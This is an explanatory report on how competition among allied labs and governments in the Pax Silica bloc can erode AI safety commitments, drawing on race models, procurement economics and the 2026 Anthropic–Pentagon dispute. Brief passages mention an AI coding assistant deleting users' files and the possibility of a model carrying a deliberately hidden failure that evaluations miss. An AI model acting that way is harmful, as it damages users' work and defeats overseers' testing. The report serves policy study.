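# Safety corner-cutting by rival labs and member governments inside an allied AI bloc

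## What is an allied AI bloc, and who competes inside it?

An allied AI bloc is a group of states that cooperate on advanced artificial intelligence, or on the supplies it needs, partly to stay ahead of a common rival. The main current example is Pax Silica, a coalition led by the United States, whose members mostly see China as the rival. Members still compete with each other. Their companies sell to the same customers, and each government wants a leading firm of its own, a bigger share of the work or earlier access to the best models. The worry is that members will give up safety commitments to gain these advantages. Safety commitments are stated promises to test, secure, restrict or delay an AI system when it may be dangerous.

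Allies can disagree over export controls, as the Netherlands and the United States do. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington and announced that his country was joining Pax Silica. On the same trip, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), he lobbied against the Match Act, an American bill that would let Washington restrict technology exports from third countries. The bill would mainly affect ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, and its sales and servicing of less advanced machines in China. Both governments want to counter China's influence over the technology, but they disagree about who should lose revenue as a result.

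Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, competes for customers with OpenAI, which is based in an allied country, the United States. At a summit in Paris chaired by the French president and the Dutch prime minister, Mistral and ASML announced that they would build computing infrastructure in Europe to train and run advanced models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the meeting that over the past year the United States, an ally, and China, a rival, had restricted access to leading technologies, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. A stronger Mistral would add to what the allies can do against China, but it would also take business from OpenAI. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone has weakened a safety rule because of this competition, but there is a clear motive to do so.

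### Three levels of competition

Labs compete with each other for government contracts, commercial customers and staff. The pressure is probably greatest on a contractor lab, a company that supplies models or research to a government or a joint project and that a competitor could replace. Such a lab can save time by testing a model for two weeks instead of six. It can also drop restrictions on how the customer may use the model, or spend less on protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

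Security shows most clearly why a lab might be reluctant to take a precaution that slows it down when its rivals do not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses a scale of five security levels, of which only the top two would protect model weights against a determined state. No company had reached even the third level when Belfield wrote. The top levels can involve intrusive staff vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices, which would slow research and put off recruits. Belfield therefore thinks companies are unlikely to go that far voluntarily unless a government requires and helps their competitors to do the same. His assessment of companies' security is two years old, but this reasoning does not depend on it.

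Member governments also compete with each other for project share (one member's portion of the work, money, control or model access in a joint effort), the success of a national champion, and prestige. When Israel signed the latest Pax Silica declaration, the head of its National AI Directorate said that the country would play a "pivotal role" in the coalition's work, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Sjoerdsma said that membership would strengthen the Dutch trading position. Unlike a lab, a government can soften the tests it demands of domestic companies, let them sell more freely abroad, or surrender its own legal power to delay a release.

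Members can also disagree about whether an ally should have a champion at all. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, has criticised "digital sovereignty", arguing that it can push states into duplicated and inefficient investments. The French or Dutch government may see one of those duplicates as its only protection against losing access to American models. Europe is in a weak position to make this case, which the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* attributes partly to the lack of a cohesive European semiconductor policy.

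Finally, the bloc as a whole competes with its adversary for military, intelligence and economic advantage. This competition mostly risks weakening the bloc's ability to delay a model's release. Governments that have promised voters to stay ahead of China will find it awkward to hold back a finished model for another three months of tests, even if several of them have doubts about it.

In practice these contests overlap. A lab that wants lighter testing can argue that delay helps China, and a minister can make the same argument for a national champion. President Emmanuel Macron told the Paris summit that Europeans had no choice but to speed up, referring to a race in which Europe trails the United States as well as China.

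### Three forms of bloc

Where the competition bites depends on what the allies actually share, and there are roughly three possibilities.

In a supply-chain coalition, governments coordinate on chips, minerals, energy and ports. The labs are not part of the agreement and keep competing as before. Member governments bargain over export rules and factories, so they are likely to quarrel more over a company like ASML than over model testing.

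Allies may also buy from the same few labs, which can happen without a treaty or a deliberate decision. Belfield counted only four or five very large technology companies, plus their partner AI developers, that could work at the frontier in 2024. Most allied governments are therefore customers. Belfield mentions defence precedents for an ally relying on a system built elsewhere, including Britain's nuclear submarines, which carry American Trident missiles. Such a buyer can ask for safety conditions, but it has little leverage if the supplier has other customers or if the US government limits what allies may have. The labs also have a reason to offer each government whatever terms it likes best.

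The closest form of cooperation is a joint project, in which several allied governments together own, fund or direct a single development effort. This could reduce competition between labs, since fewer separate teams would be racing to train the largest models. But it also creates new competition over which country hosts the computers, which companies get the work and who may use the result.

A state can belong to more than one of these arrangements. The Netherlands coordinates with the United States on supply chains, backs a European computing effort, and could still buy American models.

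### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a supply-chain coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025. Its founding signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. According to VOA, the department said at the time that the initiative was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers, not to isolate any one country. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes it more bluntly as a coalition to compete with China on the supply chains behind AI.

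Ten more countries signed the coalition's founding declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission also signed for the European Union (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). XYZ, citing the *Financial Times*, reported an expected total of 24 signatories.

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. A News reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. As far as press reports show, none of the four has signed yet. Brussels had earlier objected to vague definitions, to the word "superintelligence" and to possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate,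 according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*.

The State Department's text, available in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to a common understanding of what they should protect. It has two parts:

- Sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains. The test is whether their theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, or whether their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' security.
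- Critical infrastructure, which includes ports, transport and communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The text uses the term "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. The text does not name China, but Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the drafters had China in mind.

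The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department's release lists five proposed subjects: pro-innovation policy frameworks, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs, and security and resilience. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, still called the groups "proposed" three days after the signing. It said participants had discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months.

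The Declaration has no provision on testing models, on conditions for releasing them, or on delaying one that looks dangerous. It also does not provide for building models together. Key4biz adds that it is non-binding, allocates no money and does not divide production or technology among the signatories. Its closest thing to a safety commitment is a promise to protect sensitive technology from outsiders, which would presumably cover model weights as a kind of software. That promise does not limit what a British or American lab may itself release. The working group on security and resilience might take up such questions later.

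The agreement that organises the allies against China does not cover AI testing, although the subject came up that month in talks with China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would use a summit in Shenzhen to work out ways of warning each other about AI safety problems and sharing methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA. Allies do discuss testing among themselves. Belfield describes an international network of government AI safety institutes, with American, British, Japanese and European members, that was to evaluate frontier models.

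### A design for a joint project

Pax Silica does not build frontier models. It is less certain whether another group of allies has begun to train them jointly. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that states had held no significant dialogue on the details of such a project, but that observation is too old to rule out a joint project today. His "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI" is the fullest design considered here, but it remains a proposal.

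The members would be the United States and allied democracies such as the United Kingdom, some EU and NATO states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Chip makers, cloud providers and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic would take part as partners. Belfield's model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, which had one lead contractor, Lockheed Martin, and subcontractors from the participating countries. The programme sorted those countries into three tiers according to how much they paid. A country's tier was tied to how much technology it received, which subcontracts its firms could bid for and how early it got the aircraft. Belfield concedes that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

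He sets out five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips.
2. They build a computing cluster and train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot works, they repeat the exercise at a larger scale every one to two years.
4. Private and national projects fold into the partnership, with the allocation of scarce chips as the inducement.
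5. The partnership becomes a place where adversaries can verify what the allies are doing.

Users in member countries would access the finished model through a central service or through licensed organisations that hold a copy of its weights.

Belfield argues that the partnership would help safety because it would have such a clear lead over any rival that it could take its time. He adds that a project with several governments has to produce and discuss evidence, which makes a reckless decision by one leader less likely. He ranks the partnership above a purely private or purely national project for safety, second to a national one for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an open debate.

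The argument is much stronger on the race against China than on competition among the partners. Private labs would keep training their own frontier models until the fourth phase, so for several years the partnership would exist alongside the current race. After that, companies might well compete for its contracts, as aerospace firms did for work on the F-35. The tiers also give a government that pays more a larger share of the work and earlier access, and that government will want a return.

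Most members would also have no formal power to stop anything. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted by funding, and thinks each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects Washington to be the main decision-maker, with allies notified or consulted. An ally that thought a model unsafe could object or leave. Threatening to leave would give it some leverage, because allies supply much of what the project needs, including Dutch chip-making equipment and Taiwanese chips. But Belfield doubts that a rival project without the United States would be credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American defence. The threat would therefore be fairly weak, and a member that carried it out would lose its share of the project.

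### What counts as corner-cutting

Corner-cutting means doing less than a safety commitment requires, or weakening the commitment itself, to gain speed, contracts or market share. For example, a lab that has promised six weeks of outside testing before every release might break that promise and release a model after two. Or it might first publish a new policy that requires only two weeks. The model gets the same amount of testing either way, but in the second case the lab can truthfully claim to have followed its own rule.

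Breaking a safety rule and rewriting one leave different evidence. A breach usually stays hidden until an employee, an auditor or an accident reveals it. Anyone can spot a rewritten rule by comparing the old text with the new one, but the reason for the change is harder to establish. A lab may drop a test because it was useless, which is not corner-cutting. The term applies only if the lab wanted an advantage, so it matters when the lab made the change and what it said about its competitors at the time.

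A lab or government may also never adopt a rule. This is not strictly corner-cutting, because there is no commitment to weaken, but it can leave just as large a gap in safety. A government can fail to enforce a law, amend it, or decline to pass one. On testing, the San Francisco Declaration is an example of the last, because it contains no testing rule for signatories to break. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries had signed an earlier, separate Pax Silica declaration that committed them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A signatory that later wanted strict testing rules for its own labs might have to explain to its allies why it was departing from that commitment.

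## Why does a race lead competitors to spend less on safety?

A lab may think a safety test is worth doing and still skip it because it expects a competitor to skip the test and release first. Researchers study this problem with race models, simplified games in which each competitor decides how much speed to give up for safety. These models show which features of a competition reduce safety, such as a narrow lead or a heavy penalty for coming second, both of which can exist within a bloc of allies. The models cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI disaster is.

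### The basic model

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which depends on things like talent and money. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

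After that, only the winner's safety matters. With probability s its AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins without a disaster
- 1 − e for a team that loses to a safe winner
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity, which measures how much a team loses when another team wins safely. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. Competitors need not dislike each other to have high enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can also be high because the technology is so powerful that losing the race does serious harm. For example, two labs run by old friends would have high enmity if the loser went bankrupt.

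### Why a lead makes room for safety

Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities, and one leads the other by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. Its expected payoff would then be about s − D, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back as long as

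s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which rearranges to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win with safety just under 0.2, but it can expect 0.2 (half of 0.4) by staying behind, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it would get from losing.

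The table compares the same lead at different levels of enmity, e. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the follower's safety as (1 − e) times the leader's.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The two scores are equal in every row, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more careful. A follower can therefore make the winner less safe even if it never wins.

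Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead does, so a race between allies should be safer than one between enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken less risk with the atomic bomb if its rival in developing one had been Britain rather than Germany. But low enmity does not help much when two labs are almost level. With a lead of 0.02, even enmity of 0.2 leaves the leader with safety of only 0.1.

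The lead that matters is the one over the nearest competitor, which may be an ally. In this model, Belfield's claim that a joint project could take its time holds only if no other lab in the bloc is close behind.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk across many possible races, assuming that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. If that maximum is 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. At enmity 0.5, the figures are 42% and 67%. The exact percentages mean little because the units are arbitrary, but the risk clearly rises with the number of teams. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability, so the winner can take fewer safety precautions without losing its lead.

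Extra teams also do harm when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. A team that cuts its safety suffers the consequences only if it wins, and with five teams it usually won't. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see merging teams as the most helpful way to reduce their number. More recently, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

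Adding teams can reduce the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. The benefit is small. At enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The most surprising result concerns information. One might expect teams to behave better when they know where they stand, but Armstrong and colleagues find that the safest race is one in which no team knows even its own capability. Whether teams should know about each other depends on the case, as these figures from their formulas for two teams show:

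| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know each other's capabilities take dangerous risks when they find they are nearly tied, while teams that know only their own capability do so when they are weak and expect to be behind. Secrecy is safer if capabilities vary widely, because two weak teams rarely race each other, but openness is safer if capabilities vary less and enmity is moderate. Allies that share progress reports could therefore make their labs either more or less careful.

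### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their version two states compete, and a higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness, m. The chance that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (score 1 − score 2)))

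At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the race approaches the original model. Suppose two equally capable states start with the same safety, and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

This makes a large difference to closely matched competitors. In the original model, two equally capable labs both drop to zero safety at any enmity above zero, because the smallest cut in safety wins the race. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs, two equally capable states that know they are level choose safety of 2/(m × e), capped at 1, where e is enmity. At enmity 0.9, they choose full safety when m is 2, 0.44 when m is 5, and 0.22 when m is 10. At enmity 0.2, they stay fully safe even when m is 10. So low enmity between allies can protect safety in a close race, provided that luck still plays a fair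 part in who wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the United States then spent heavily and took more risks. The example is suggestive at best, since the United States also entered the war in those years.

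If AI progress comes mainly from training larger versions of known systems, the race is probably quite decisive. A government tender could be too, if officials just pick the model with the best test score.

Decisiveness also affects whether information makes a race safer. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. They cite Cold War cases of both effects. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented some of the rush. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, revealed a close race and pushed Washington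 to speed up its satellite programme. These cases fit the model, but they are weaker evidence that anyone skipped precautions, because they mostly show states building faster.

### A race of many rounds

Real labs release one model after another and can react to what their competitors did last time. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model the race as a series of development steps, at each of which a team plays SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE team spends resources on precautions. An UNSAFE team spends none and moves faster, but if it is found out, it earns nothing from that step.

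Many of their calculations use a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, and an UNSAFE team that moves 1.5 times as fast. Teams divide the market according to their speed. Their formulas then give the following payoffs per round, before any disaster:

| Own play | Rival's play | Payoff if UNSAFE teams are never caught | Payoff if each is caught half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 1 | 1 |
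| SAFE | UNSAFE | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 2 | 1.5 |

Without detection, a team does better by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch half of unsafe play, a team facing an UNSAFE rival does better by playing SAFE, because the rival is often caught and the SAFE team then has the market to itself.

The team that finishes the race first also wins a large prize, but a team that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that destroys all its gains. A team that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more instead of working out the best one in advance, so unsafe play can spread.

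The outcome depends on how close the finish is. If teams expect to finish soon, the final prize dwarfs the income from each round. Write v for the speed of an UNSAFE team, with a SAFE team's speed as 1. Two conditions then matter:

- Teams are better off if all of them play SAFE when p > 1 − 1/v.
- SAFE play tends to spread when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

The second condition is harder to meet because an UNSAFE team takes the whole prize from a SAFE rival and still gets half of it against another UNSAFE team. With v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the teams would gain from playing SAFE, yet they drift into playing UNSAFE. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single UNSAFE team can beat all the SAFE ones.

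Neither condition includes the chance of being caught. A team that gets caught loses one round's income, which is trivial compared with the prize. Han and colleagues find the same result when the team also loses the income from several later rounds. To deter corner-cutting, an inspector would have to threaten the prize itself, for instance by stopping the release of the winning model.

In a long race, by contrast, detection and retaliation both matter a great deal. Han and colleagues include a strategy that starts SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. With the same numbers and no detection, this strategy tends to displace UNSAFE play once p is above 25%, whereas always playing SAFE does so only above about 64%. Retaliation is little use in a short race, because the UNSAFE team has already won by the time its rival can respond.

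Han and colleagues also conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But they measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone who is not racing. A government that has to protect the public should not rely on that conclusion.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave a similar game to human players and calculated what two players earn if each sticks to one strategy. Two SAFE players get 59 each. If there is no disaster, two UNSAFE players get 68 each, while an UNSAFE player facing a SAFE one gets 121.6 and the SAFE player gets 5.4. When the risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%, a player does best by matching the other's strategy, so it is stable for both to play SAFE or for both to play UNSAFE. In that range, the players' main problem is trust. In the experiment,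 falling behind drove people to unsafe play.

Falling behind may lead only some competitors to spend less on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is behind waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or too far behind to have a chance. If it is very hostile and fairly capable, it deploys early, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. On this account, a trailing ally should be less dangerous than a trailing enemy, at least if the ally accepts second place.

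Competitors might also slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would do so without government intervention. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race, and can change it at any time. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is only slightly more advanced than what is safe, but race if it is far more advanced. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make a pause more likely. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can, so funding that research would not by itself guarantee restraint.

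*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes to Fudenberg and Koh the finding that hidden capabilities make this kind of restraint harder to sustain. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who often prefer secrecy, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Allies with safety commitments are closer to labs that have agreed to slow down and need to see whether the others are doing so.

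### How well the assumptions fit AI labs

These models assume that safety slows a developer down, which is only partly true. A commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race* discussion of the Armstrong model argued that teams have to be safe in some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. Labs have a commercial incentive to fix faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant deleting their files, and competition might strengthen that incentive. The models apply better to precautions that take time and mainly protect other people, such as tests of whether an AI system would help someone build biological weapons. They also apply to the strict security measures that Belfield describes.

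Reducing the time and money that safety work takes would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn of risk compensation, in which a competitor responds to a safer technology by deploying a more powerful and dangerous version of it. For example, a lab that learns to run its tests in half the time might use the saved time to release sooner.

The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that this assumption may fail if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery make a monopoly impossible. Allied labs already sell competing models side by side, and a government can split a contract between them. When second place is worth having, enmity is lower and the leader can spend more on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack,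 2021) shows that promising to give away part of the winner's profits can have the same effect.

But with several winners, more than one system could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a race in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each state's precautions slow only itself, while overall safety depends partly on its rival, so both have less reason to be careful. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered (unless it was already at the maximum). Whether a bloc with several successful labs is safer than a winner-take-all race depends on the relative strength of the two effects, and the models do not establish which is stronger.

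These models also don't describe a bloc very closely. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, although an American lab would presumably mind losing to a Chinese lab more than to a British one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses two identical players, which it describes as consistent with the race between the United States and China, but it notes that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. A model with both allied and hostile rivals could give a different answer.

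Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. This would fit a catastrophe that kills everyone, and Bova and colleagues suggest that it could also fit a lesser accident that led to a complete ban on the technology. But many accidents would harm some teams more than others. For example, a lab that damaged another country's power grid might still keep its main contract.

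The race tends to become less safe when a disaster harms the lab that caused it less than its rival. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could stay ahead with a safety level of 0.4. If the lab responsible for a disaster keeps a tenth of the winner's prize while the other lab loses everything, the follower has more reason to take risks, and the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead.

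Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear a disaster more than autocracies do, and show that a cautious state chooses less safety against a careless rival than against another cautious state. The same could happen between allies. If one member government expects most of the damage from an accident to fall abroad, it may let its labs take more risks, and labs in a more cautious member state would then be under pressure to follow.

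## How does competition for government contracts weaken a lab's safeguards?

A government buying AI systems can compare suppliers on capability, price and delivery date, but it can tell much less about how safe each system is. Labs competing for the contract therefore have a reason to put their effort into what the government can compare. If one lab insists on a safeguard the government dislikes, the government can also buy from another.

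Race models don't include customers, so they leave out the pressure of competing for government contracts. In those models, a lab with a long lead has room to be careful, but in a government tender it may still lose to a slightly weaker lab that offers more accommodating terms. The best-documented example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

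### Why safety is hard to buy

An official can compare two models by asking them the same thousand questions and counting the right answers. It is much harder to check that a model will almost never do something dangerous. If a model completes 3,000 trial tasks without a dangerous action, the official can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a dangerous action, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

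The Pentagon's contracts with AI labs suggest that it knows less than they do about the risks of their future models. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of records from these deals, which the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four labs were to provide "risk forecasting" about the dangers of their own future models, on the grounds that they understood what was coming. But a lab that wants another contract has little reason to volunteer bad news about its next model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told the outlet that the arrangement was a conflict of interest.

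The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They give it realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work. These tests should catch frequent errors but could easily miss a rare or deliberately hidden failure. The government's lawyers similarly argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

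### How effort moves to what the buyer measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model an agent who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure the results of some better than others. If time spent on one task makes the other harder to do, a bigger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. An example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so spends less time on anything outside the test.

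Suppose a lab has 100 staff-weeks to split between capability and safety work before a tender, and the benefit it gets from each grows with the square root of the time spent. If the lab values the two equally, it spends 50 weeks on each. If the prospect of the contract doubles the value of capability work, the best split becomes 80 weeks on capability and 20 on safety. If it triples that value, the split becomes 90 and 10, so the lab does a fifth as much safety work as before, even though it values that work just as much.

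Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better with weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, when an important task is hard to measure. People often do a reasonable amount of unrewarded work if nothing pulls them away from it. Awarding a government contract to the model with the highest benchmark score pulls labs away from safety work that the benchmark doesn't measure.

A government can write safety into the contract instead, but only partly. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain why in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using a private prison as their main example. A contract can specify the size of the cells, but not everything about how guards should treat prisoners. The contractor keeps what it saves, so it has a reason to make any saving the contract allows. If hiring less experienced guards saves it $2 million a year and does $5 million worth of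 harm, the contractor still profits. A public manager has less reason to make the same cut, since he would need approval and would keep little of the money.

An AI contract might likewise require the lab to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab could hire ten specialists for six weeks or two for one week, and either might meet the contract's wording. Competition makes the cheaper option more tempting. Suppose two labs can each deliver a model for $180 million with thorough testing or $160 million with thin testing. A lab that plans on thin testing can bid $170 million and make a profit, while a careful lab would lose money at that price. If officials cannot tell the two offers apart, the careful lab must lose the contract, take a loss or test less.

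Hart and colleagues also point out that private contractors have stronger reasons to innovate than public employees do, and they think the case for private provision is strong in weapons production. Their warning applies where a supplier can save a lot of money by cutting something important that the contract doesn't specify, so it doesn't mean that governments should build every model themselves.

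### Why a replacement supplier weakens a refusal

The government may also see a safeguard and want it removed. The lab's bargaining power then depends on whether the government can get what it wants elsewhere.

Let R be what the contract is worth to the lab, and V what the lab thinks it is worth to keep the safeguard in force. Let q be the chance that at least one rival will accept the government's terms. If the lab gives in, it gets R. If it refuses and no rival steps in, the government has to concede, and the lab gets R + V. If a rival does step in, the lab gets nothing. Refusing is then worthwhile only if

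(1 − q)(R + V) > R

which rearranges to V > qR/(1 − q). The table shows how quickly this threshold rises if each rival independently has a 50% chance of accepting.

| Number of rivals | Chance that at least one accepts | How much the lab must value the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | The same as the contract |
| 2 | 75% | 3 times the contract |
| 3 | 88% | 7 times the contract |
| 5 | 97% | 31 times the contract |

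A lab might reason that the government will get what it wants anyway, so the lab may as well take the money and keep some influence. If every lab reasons this way, the safeguard disappears even though they would all have preferred to keep it.

The calculation leaves out some reasons to refuse. A lab may not want its own model involved, whatever others do, and customers or staff may reward it for refusing. If rivals are poor substitutes, the government may also accept the safeguard rather than switch.

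An allied bloc gives both governments and labs more alternatives. A government has more labs to choose from if one refuses to weaken its safeguards, although it may be reluctant to give a foreign lab its most secret work. A lab that loses one ministry's business can sell to another member government. If a joint project bought on behalf of every member, a lab that refused its demands would have no other public-sector customers.

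### When a second supplier helps

A second supplier makes the government safer when the government is more careful than the lab, because officials can withdraw a dangerously faulty model much more easily if another can take over its work. In early 2026 the Pentagon had few such alternatives. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic told them to stop using it. That dependence would presumably also have made it hard to withdraw Claude over a safety fault.

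Competition can also help if poor quality becomes obvious after the purchase. A lab whose model keeps corrupting logistics records might lose its contract renewal to a more reliable rival. Competition helps less when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, such as a citizen whose data an agency has searched without her knowledge.

The danger is greatest when a lab is more careful than the government and a rival is willing to drop the safeguard. A minimum standard for every supplier, perhaps enforced by one common certifier, would prevent the government from seeking out a more permissive lab. In 2026 the Pentagon instead limited the restrictions that suppliers could impose.

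### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got dedicated "Claude Gov" models in March 2025. According to the US District Court order, the commercial model has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon also allowed uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

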